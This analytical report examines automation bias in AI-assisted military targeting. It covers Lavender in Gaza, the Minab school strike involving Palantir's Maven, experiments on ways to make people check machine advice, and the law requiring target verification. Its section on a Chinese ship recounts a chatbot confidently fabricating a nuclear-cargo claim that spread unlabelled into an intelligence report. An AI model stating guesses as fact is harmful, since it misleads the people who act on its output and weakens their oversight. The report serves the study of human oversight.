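The army seems to have been short of time mostly by choice. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 officers could manage in a month of eight-hour days. A strike may become urgent once a suspect arrives at a known address, but an officer can check days earlier whether he is a militant.

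### Who decided that ten per cent was acceptable

The Washington Post's December 2024 account focused more on commanders. People familiar with the system said the army had required two pieces of human-source intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Some researchers cite this account to argue that command policy on acceptable error mattered more than officers' deference to the machine.

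Such a rule can affect how many wrong targets are approved. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and a human source mistakenly confirms a wrong name 30% of the time. Requiring one source would let 30 wrong names through, while requiring two independent sources would let through 9. The army could therefore more than triple the number of wrongly approved targets by dropping the second source, even if its officers trusted the software as much as before.

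On this view, an officer who approves one of Lavender's names in 20 seconds may know that one name in ten is wrong and approve it because her superiors have accepted that rate. It is hard to call this automation bias on her part, because they have already decided how much reliance is warranted. Training her to be more sceptical would achieve little unless her commanders also let her act on her doubts.

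The argument is limited, however, because commanders can overtrust software too, and a policy based on one check of a few hundred names may be an example. A permissive rule also doesn't stop a careful officer from looking longer. The evidence supports the researchers' argument to the extent that policy appears to have removed the time and independent information a careful officer would have needed.

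### How a school in Minab stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American strike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports these findings and adds that a UN communication in July mentioned at least 168 deaths.

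The American government has been less direct. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East as head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. But the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in late September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

The school stood beside, or perhaps within, a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post (2026) examined satellite pictures with outside experts and found that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and had a visible outdoor play area by 2017. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, also lists brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground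 markings by 2018. These are outsiders' inferences, but they are some of the firmest evidence in the case because others can examine the same site in commercial satellite pictures.

American records still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the entry.

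The Decoder credits this reporting to the Los Angeles Times, but it also says the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, replied to questions from Bloomberg. The newspaper had probably reprinted a Bloomberg story, so the two are probably not separate confirmations.

The weakness existed before the AI. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data were 10 or 20 years old.

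The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images of the school. If so, the age of the images can't fully explain the mistake, because images from 2019 should already have shown the entrances and the play area. Perhaps the images were too unclear, or the people who looked at them assumed the database entry was correct and were checking something else, such as where to aim.

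### The reviews that might have caught it

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the normal process for such a target. The compound was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. People would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures in detail. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked. Most were former officials explaining the usual process, so this part of the account is largely inference about Minab.

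The Decoder mentions an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. An anonymous former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out vetting for Minab. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing imagery with AI, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

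The military had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff fell by about 90%, and Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the school site before the strike. ProPublica reports that, the year before, Trump administration officials had sidelined a plan to reduce civilian deaths when it was close to implementation.

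The target database held the same wrong entry that the software used, so more time to check it would not have helped a reviewer. According to Albergotti, however, an internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Five minutes might therefore have been enough for a reviewer who looked outside the military's records.

### The first day and the Maven Smart System

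According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The Decoder reports that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Commanders may reject suggestions and choose other targets, so neither account shows that AI suggested every target American forces hit.

A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each target depended on how many people were reviewing and when they started. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock for the previous 48 hours would have had about 29 minutes per target, and a single reviewer less than three. The published accounts don't give the number of reviewers, so nobody outside the military can say how hurried they were. However, Bloomberg's sources say staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts.

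The main software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite imagery, radar and other intelligence, and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Albergotti writes that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them.

Named officials have confirmed parts of this. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven had identified which unit was best placed to strike a target in Iran and had generated plans of attack. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that he was addressing Palantir's conference, where he had little reason to discuss its faults. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Project Maven's algorithms helped to identify targets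 for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual American strikes.

No named official has described Maven's part in the Minab strike in comparable detail. Bloomberg's account comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes relays their claims that Maven included the school site in its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. According to Erfan's summary, some staff had also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

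If these claims are true, staff made a commission error by approving the site and an omission error by taking the lack of a warning to mean that the data were sound. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. So the staff may have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility.

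### People or software

Early reports mostly blamed the school strike on people and old data. NPR (2026) quoted N. R. Jenzen-Jones, a weapons analyst, who inferred from public evidence, such as video of the missile, that an intelligence failure during targeting was the most likely explanation. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relayed a New York Times report that the military's inquiry would probably blame outdated information. In an article of 18 March, Albergotti argued that AI was unlikely to have made this mistake, because it was mainly used for unidentified or moving targets and analysts had chosen the compound long before.

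Bloomberg also reported, in September, that people had let the database go out of date. It disagreed with Albergotti about Maven, reporting that the system had a part in choosing the site for the first day. Bloomberg's sources seem better placed to know this, because they took part in the review of this strike, while most of Albergotti's described normal practice or knew only aspects of the campaign. But nobody outside the Pentagon can compare the sources' statements with the full report.

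The people and organizations assigning blame all have interests at stake. Officers may prefer to blame software or staff cuts for a failure that was partly their own. Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. Shanahan helped start Maven and so has a stake in its reputation, but his criticism of commanders and his warning about overreliance on machines don't obviously serve it. Erfan's headline claims that the Pentagon itself blames AI, which goes further than the article does. The Pentagon has published no findings.

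The military says publicly that people decide. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes an 11 March statement that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. Neither statement conflicts with Bloomberg's account, because an officer who approves a recommendation because she trusts it too much has still made the final decision.

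| Claim about Minab | Who supports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An American strike hit the school | UN mission; Cooper, cautiously | Published findings and a named official |
| The site looked like a school by 2018 | Satellite pictures | Inference that others can check |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached commanders | Investigators, probably through Bloomberg | Unpublished inquiry |
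| Maven recommended the site | People involved in the internal review, through Bloomberg | Anonymous account of an unpublished inquiry |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | The same people | The same, and a judgement about other people's thinking |
| A person made the final decision | The US military's stated policy; Petraeus | An official rule, and a retired general's belief |

Staff working without Maven might well have bombed the school too, because the database entry would have been just as wrong and the compound was probably already on the list. But slower work would probably have produced fewer targets for the first day, which might have left Minab off that day's list or given someone time to look at a recent picture. Overreliance on Maven could therefore have contributed to the strike even though it didn't create the database error.

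### The unpublished inquiry and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon began its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July an anonymous official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Later that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were pressing for the results.

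By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported the same plan that day. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the report or announced a release date.

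Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software before the public learned what the inquiry had found, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

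Erfan treats the new features as a sign that the software had been part of the problem. That inference is weak, because a company can add a safeguard against somebody else's mistake. A feature that might have saved the school shows only that Maven could have helped prevent the mistake.

The public information is probably the most useful addition, because it gives reviewers a source other than the faulty database. But Maven still can't correct an outdated entry in the authoritative databases. Analysts have to do that, and if they don't, the same entry can mislead the next person who uses it.

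Automatic flags may also encourage the reliance that Bloomberg's sources criticised. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated entries, and reviewers working unaided would find half of them, leaving 10. If Maven flags 16 of the 20 and reviewers stop checking anything without a flag, 4 remain. If it flags only 8, 12 remain, which is worse than having no flags. Central Command would need to test how many outdated entries Maven misses before letting staff assume that unflagged entries are current.

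### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous people familiar with the episode. The other published accounts are based on theirs.

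*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

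The military began planning to board the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready, and one of them and a third source said aircraft were already in the air. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's account that officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the claim about the cargo was wrong, and they called off the interception.

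No official has publicly confirmed or denied any of this. Raw Story writes that the Pentagon and the special operations command declined to comment, while Schuler writes that they did not respond. Central Command did not immediately reply, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't verify that claim.

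The chatbot's identity is also unknown. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026) says it may have been a commercial or government product. An official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added. Either kind can state a guess as confidently as a fact. This guess may have been especially hard to notice because it appeared among genuine secret intelligence.

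The analyst may have shown automation bias, though the accounts don't say whether the analyst checked the answer. TechSpot mentions growing pressure on analysts to issue reports faster with AI, so haste may have contributed. The report looked like any other intelligence report, and the people who received it apparently did not know that AI had helped to write it. They can therefore hardly have deferred to a machine, and instead trusted a colleague and a familiar format.

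This could make an officer less careful than she would be with an openly AI-generated recommendation. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky found that Israeli military personnel preferred human intelligence, so an officer would be more likely to trust a chatbot's mistake if it appeared in an analyst's report. Rules that applied only to systems the military officially classes as decision support would not cover such reports either.

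### Did the human check work?

People discovered the error and stopped the operation, and according to the published accounts nobody boarded the ship. They also examined the intelligence behind the finished report, which a real check requires. If the military's only safeguard had been the analyst who used the chatbot, the boarding would presumably have gone ahead.

The final check caught the false claim, but only after it had passed the analyst, the people who circulated the report and those who planned the interception. The claim also became harder to stop at each stage. An official who questions a draft report causes a short delay, but one who questions it when aircraft are already in the air must interrupt an operation that senior officers have approved.

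The accounts don't explain why officials looked again, and how reassuring this is depends partly on the reason. If every boarding requires someone to trace the intelligence back to its source, that procedure may catch the next false report too. But if one official happened to find this report odd, a different official might miss the next one. Schuler cites CNN's finding that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, which makes it a bit more plausible that officials caught the error by luck.

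As with Petrov's false alarm, a single success is modest evidence that the final check is reliable. Suppose an observer thought it equally likely that the check catches 90% of such errors or only 30%. After one catch, the probability of the better check rises to 75%, which leaves a one in four chance that most false reports get through. If ten false reports reached the check in a year, even one that catches 80% would let two through. US officials told CNN that this was not the military's only problem with AI hallucinations, but gave no number.

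Two features of the case also made the error easier to catch. Forces need time to reach and board a ship, and the risk of a fight with China gave officials an unusually strong reason to look again. The captain with forty seconds to decide about a truck has neither advantage. The episode suggests that people can catch a plausible machine error when they have time and access to the original material, but it is poor evidence about decisions made with neither.

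### Why these cases give no error rate

Nobody knows how many recommendations officers reviewed in these wars, how many were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones they rejected. One known mistake among more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran is a rate of about 0.1%, but the true rate is higher if any other target was wrong. The rate of mistaken strikes also differs from the share of bad recommendations that officers failed to catch. Calculating that share requires knowing how many they stopped, and the public would hear of very few of those.

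The 10% figure for Lavender counts wrong names on a list before review, while the 0.1% figure for Iran counts buildings that American forces hit, so the two can't be compared. The ship case involves a third kind of error, a false statement in a report.

Figures for the software's accuracy don't help much either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. If their mistakes are independent, Maven is right in only about 22% of the cases where exactly one of them is, so an analyst who disagrees with it should usually keep her own answer. But the figures are at least two years old, and they measure object recognition in images, whereas the problem at Minab was an outdated record of what a building was used for.

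Separating automation bias from the other causes is harder still. At Minab, staff had wrong data, little civilian-harm support, orders for an extensive first day of strikes, and software, Maven, that some of them reportedly trusted too much. A correct database entry would probably have saved the school. A civilian-harm specialist with a recent image, or a commander who asked for fewer targets, might also have saved it. Since any one of these could have been enough to prevent the strike, it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the blame.

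In Gaza, a 20-second approval could come from trust in the Lavender software, obedience to a permissive policy or indifference to the result, and all three would look the same in a record of approvals. An experiment could separate these causes by giving officers the same targets, orders and time, with and without the software's recommendation, but wars don't provide that comparison.

Armies could still use their own records to check how well reviewers catch errors. If Maven or Lavender logs what each reviewer opened and for how long, an auditor could draw a random sample of approved and rejected targets, recheck them against fresh intelligence and estimate how many errors the reviewers caught. The auditor would need sources other than the original database, or the recheck would repeat the database's mistakes.

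## Tests of measures that make people check the machine

Researchers have tested many ways of making people check a machine's advice, mostly with doctors or with members of the public doing online tasks. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that getting people to verify advice is more promising than explaining the advice to them. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which a measure improved reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six in which it had no clear effect.

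### Recording an answer first

Software can hide its recommendation until the officer has recorded her own answer. The captain would watch the unlabelled video, enter "launcher" or "harmless", and only then see the label, so the label could not influence where she looked.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for signs of disease in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others saw them only after recording their own. On findings that experts seldom disagree about, those who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%).

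Suppose the same percentages applied to 1,000 strike recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Advice shown first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations approved | 38 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 36 of 900 | 54 of 900 |
| Total errors | 74 | 88 |

Answering first prevents 4 commission errors and adds 18 rejections of sound advice. An army needs both figures to judge the measure, because the first alone would make it look like a success and the total number of errors alone would make it look like a failure. An army should adopt the measure if it considers a wrongful strike more than 4.5 times as bad as a missed one. The differences in the radiologists' results are small enough to be chance, so the example shows how the trade-off works but does not predict its size.

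Answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists, who took about 190 seconds per image either way. One reason may be that they hardly used the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings, which was about 5% of those that differed from the AI's.

Bad advice can still mislead people who answer before seeing it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading radiographs gave an answer before seeing the AI's. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Romeo and Conti describe work by Cabitza and colleagues in which doctors who answered first tended to cling to their answer or to become complacent when the AI agreed with them.

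Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 American physicians did better answering before or after consulting a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians scored 75% on written cases without AI, 82% when they answered before consulting it and 85% when they consulted it first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case. The researchers didn't plant wrong advice, so the trial provides little evidence about commission errors.

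It did reveal a flaw in how such a system can work. When the software received the physician's answer before giving its own, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it worked alone. An officer who typed "launcher" into a system like that might get her own guess back as confirmation. The software should therefore generate its recommendation before it receives her answer.

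Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is the only measure tested directly under a deadline. In the alien puzzles, even hurried people followed bad advice less often if they answered first, but they took 14 seconds longer, about a third of the captain's forty seconds. Swaroop and colleagues suggest reserving the slower procedure for people who tend to rely on the AI too much, since they have the most to gain.

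### Prompts and delays

Having people answer before they see the machine's answer is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick judgement to make a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these began in medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

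Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

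When the AI was wrong, people with one of these three obstacles chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for other people who used the AI. None of the three clearly worked better than the others. The obstacles removed only part of the harm from the bad advice, since people who had one still identified the right ingredient in only 27% of these cases, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

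The obstacles also did not improve results overall. Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one. They did much better with an obstacle when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse with one when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants also found the systems with obstacles more complex.

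An officer with 40 seconds to decide could still wait 30 seconds for the software's label if she can watch the video in the meantime. She loses only the time she would have spent on the label. But if the software disagrees with her, the remaining 10 seconds may be too short to work out why.

A prompt that appears only when person and machine disagree takes less time. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 Chinese physicians ten written cases. The physicians answered each case before seeing ChatGPT's diagnosis. One group saw a reminder of their responsibility when they disagreed with ChatGPT, and 72% of their final diagnoses were right, compared with 59% in the control group.

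That is a large gain from a simple prompt, though each group had only 24 physicians. The gain may not reflect better checking. The prompted physicians also agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the control group, so they may have improved mainly by accepting good advice. The prompt appears only when the user and the AI disagree, so it does nothing when an officer and the software make the same mistake. Liu and Wu tested it without a deadline, and they warn that people may stop noticing such prompts over time.

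### Confidence figures and warnings

If the screen displayed the software's error rate, an officer with limited time could better choose which recommendations to check. The captain's "91%" would help her more if the screen also showed that the software is right only 60% of the time at dusk.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The ratings were averages from three AI models of different makes. Physicians with the display scored 7.6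 percentage points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging because the participants were professionals and a coloured light takes about a second to read. But the score combines sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't show how much each kind of error fell. The light also had an unusually good chance of working, because the researchers had inserted the errors by hand and three other models had no particular reason to share them. Military programs that read the same outdated database might share its errors and all show green.

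Other displays have done less well. According to Raees and Papangelis, showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect. In the meal experiment, a confidence figure worked no better than an explanation alone. Romeo and Conti cite a simulation by Tatasciore and Loft in which 160 students managed uncrewed vehicles, and feedback meant to calibrate their trust did not help them. They also describe a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which people checked less when the screen combined everything into one score, although their decisions were no worse.

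*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a written warning to verify the AI's advice with red highlighting on the words the AI was least certain about. The 400 online participants answered hard logic questions and estimated the number of objects in pictures. On the logic questions, only the warning significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, but it didn't detectably raise the number of right answers. Participants got 46% of the logic questions right with advice. They would have got 62% if they had always picked the right answer when either they or the AI had it. The researchers doubt that a fixed warning would keep working, because people learn to ignore one that appears every time.

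Software could also withhold its recommendation when the person's own judgement is likely to be better. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Noti and Chen in which this improved people's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Withholding advice adds no reading time, so it should suit decisions made to a deadline. But someone must know in advance where the software is weak, and an officer might assume that an unlabelled truck is harmless.

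### Explanations

People often treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, though in theory it should help them find the flaw in a recommendation. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 92 radiologists reading mammograms with heatmaps, which colour the areas that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged radiologists to diagnose disease that wasn't there, probably because the radiologists looked at the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

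In other experiments in the review, complex explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Short explanations suit a deadline, so an officer in a hurry is likely to get the kind that is riskiest when the AI is wrong.

Explanations can help when they make the machine's advice easier to check. Romeo and Conti cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people solving maze puzzles relied less on wrong advice when the explanation was easy to use and the task was otherwise hard. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with language models in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when the text included sources or when a faulty explanation contradicted itself.

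The captain has nothing to check if the explanation is "shape and movement match a launcher." If it is "left the depot at 17:10, according to a patrol," she knows whom to call, though a call may take longer than forty seconds. Added detail made the Israeli personnel less wary of AI, and neutral explanations made people in the US Army Research Laboratory's experiment follow its recommendations more often, but neither result shows that people caught more wrong recommendations.

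### A second reviewer or a second AI

A second reviewer catches some of the errors that the first one misses. The earlier reviewer catches 30 of 100 wrong recommendations and rejects 90 of 900 right ones. If an equally skilled colleague reviews the same recommendations independently, and either can stop a strike, together they catch 51 wrong ones and reject 171 right ones. Total review time rises from 5.6 hours to about 11. If 60 of the wrong recommendations come from bad data that both reviewers rely on, and neither can catch those, the two together catch only about 20, compared with 12 for one reviewer.

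The calculation is valid only if the two officers judge independently. A second officer who can see that the first has approved a target will be tempted to defer to that approval, just as with the machine's advice. Each should therefore answer before seeing the other's verdict. Two officers working in parallel could do that within forty seconds, but passing the case from one to the other would probably take too long.

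Direct tests are scarce. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that improved reliance, but nearly all their studies used lay people. People may also ask for help at the wrong times. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start said they would consult a colleague on 22% of the critical findings that they had spotted and the AI had not. They said they would do so on 1% of the findings of any kind that they and the AI agreed were present. A colleague would therefore almost never see a mistake that the radiologist and the AI shared.

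A second AI is faster than a second person. The best evidence that a second AI can help professionals is the traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial. A lone dissenting AI also made Tsuchiya and Baba's participants less inclined to follow the majority. Both benefits depend on the second system making different mistakes from the first, for example because it uses a different sensor.

### Practice with wrong recommendations

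Officers could train on recommendations that the instructor knows to be wrong and learn afterwards which ones they missed. No published trial appears to have compared such drills with ordinary training, with or without a deadline.

The nearest evidence is an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, in which some of the 116 participants saw a system's weaknesses early and others saw its strengths. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do. Experts were especially sensitive to the order, and seeing the weaknesses first could leave them with lasting distrust. A drill in which half the recommendations are wrong could therefore teach officers to reject good advice. Instructors would do better to teach the basics first, then mix in errors at a realistic rate.

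General training in AI does not fully protect people from flawed AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared flawed advice with error-free advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

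Skill at the underlying task offers more protection, but only partial protection. In a mammogram study that Romeo and Conti describe, wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

An army could also plant wrong recommendations in an officer's normal queue, provided that approving one could never launch a weapon. Checking ten in a shift of 200 recommendations would take her about three minutes, at 20 seconds each. Errors would be less rare, which should help her keep looking for them. Her commander could count how many she catches and, after ten shifts and 100 planted errors, estimate her catch rate to within about 9 percentage points.

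### Fewer cases per reviewer

A limit on cases would give each officer more time for each recommendation and remove the pressure of the next case in the queue. It wouldn't change a deadline set by events on the battlefield, such as the movement of a truck.

Nobody seems to have tested such a limit in a trial either. The best evidence on workload is observational. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and each was reading nearly twice as many scans per month.

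Rising workload could have made them less careful, but they may also have learned that the software was usually right. Patient mortality didn't change, which gives some reason to prefer the second explanation, though deaths are a crude measure of how often clots were missed or wrongly reported. Telling the two explanations apart would require assigning caseloads at random.

Limiting how fast officers review recommendations would require more officers. If each review took three minutes instead of 20 seconds, the 1,000 recommendations one officer now handles in a day would need nine officers. An army that won't provide the other eight must settle for fewer targets or shorter reviews.

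### Changing the organisation

Prompts, displays and drills are all ways to make an individual officer check the machine better. Her commanders decide the staffing, the rewards she faces, the data she can consult and what happens to her refusals.

Making the individual more responsible has worked poorly in tests. In Liu and Wu's trial, physicians who read that they bore full responsibility were right 60% of the time, about the same as the control group. Those who read that they shared it equally with the AI's developers were right 50% of the time, although that drop could be chance. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing responsibility didn't significantly increase checking, but telling people that the system could make errors did. These were only statements on a screen, so they are a weak test of real liability. When Shaw and Nave rewarded right answers to puzzles and also gave immediate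 feedback, people rejected wrong advice twice as often.

None of these experiments tested protection for people who refuse. An army could promise not to penalize officers for refusals they can justify from the evidence they had, and could stop judging units by the number of targets they approve. These changes would take no time at the screen. They might also lead officers to reject more sound recommendations, so commanders would need to track how often officers reject both sound and unsound ones.

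Independent data can expose errors that a reviewer could not find by thinking harder. Suppose again that 60 of 100 wrong recommendations come from records that the reviewer also uses, and that she catches 12 of the other 40. A prompt that doubled her success on those 40 would raise the number of errors caught to 24. If a separate source exposed half of the 60, the number would rise to 42, even if she were no more careful. The public information added to Maven after the Minab strike is this kind of measure. Looking something up takes time, but analysts can do it before a target becomes urgent.

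Audits of overrides show whether people were right to overrule the machine. Goldsmith-Pinkham audited radiologists' decisions using later scans. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software had not reported, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the software. Some of the original diagnoses were presumably wrong, though treatment may have dissolved other clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the software reported, while others rejected almost none. A hospital could use such records to find the people at both extremes.

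An army would also need to audit approvals, because officers who approve everything leave no refusals to examine. Refusals are harder to follow up in war than in a hospital, where the patient often comes back for another scan. To learn whether the captain was right to reject a truck as a target, someone has to keep tracking it with a drone that commanders may want elsewhere.

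## What law and military policy require of the human operator

An operator's approval is a real check only if the operator has time, independent information and the authority to refuse. Law or military policy could require armies to provide all three. Most current rules instead require that a person stay involved and take care, and they let the commanders who set the pace of operations decide how much time and information the operator gets.

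### The duty to verify a target

The main rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which was added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and must not launch a disproportionate attack. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but most international lawyers regard these duties as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

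Article 57 requires a captain to do everything feasible to verify the target, so pressing accept without looking at the video falls short even if the truck turns out to be a launcher. The duty to cancel an attack also implies that someone must be able to stop it. But the article sets no minimum time, number of sources or level of certainty, so a rating of 91% doesn't by itself determine whether she has complied.

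How much checking the law requires depends on what is "feasible", which many states take to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. If a truck will reach a village in forty seconds, watching the video and making one radio call may be all that is feasible, so a hurried check can be lawful.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse when the army created the hurry. A five-minute search of public records for each of 1,000 planned targets would take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people. A large army would struggle to argue that this is infeasible. Since Article 57 also binds those who plan attacks, a commander who allows only 20 seconds per target may be in breach even if the officer at the screen does all she can in that time. The law is unsettled on how far a self-imposed shortage of time counts as an excuse.

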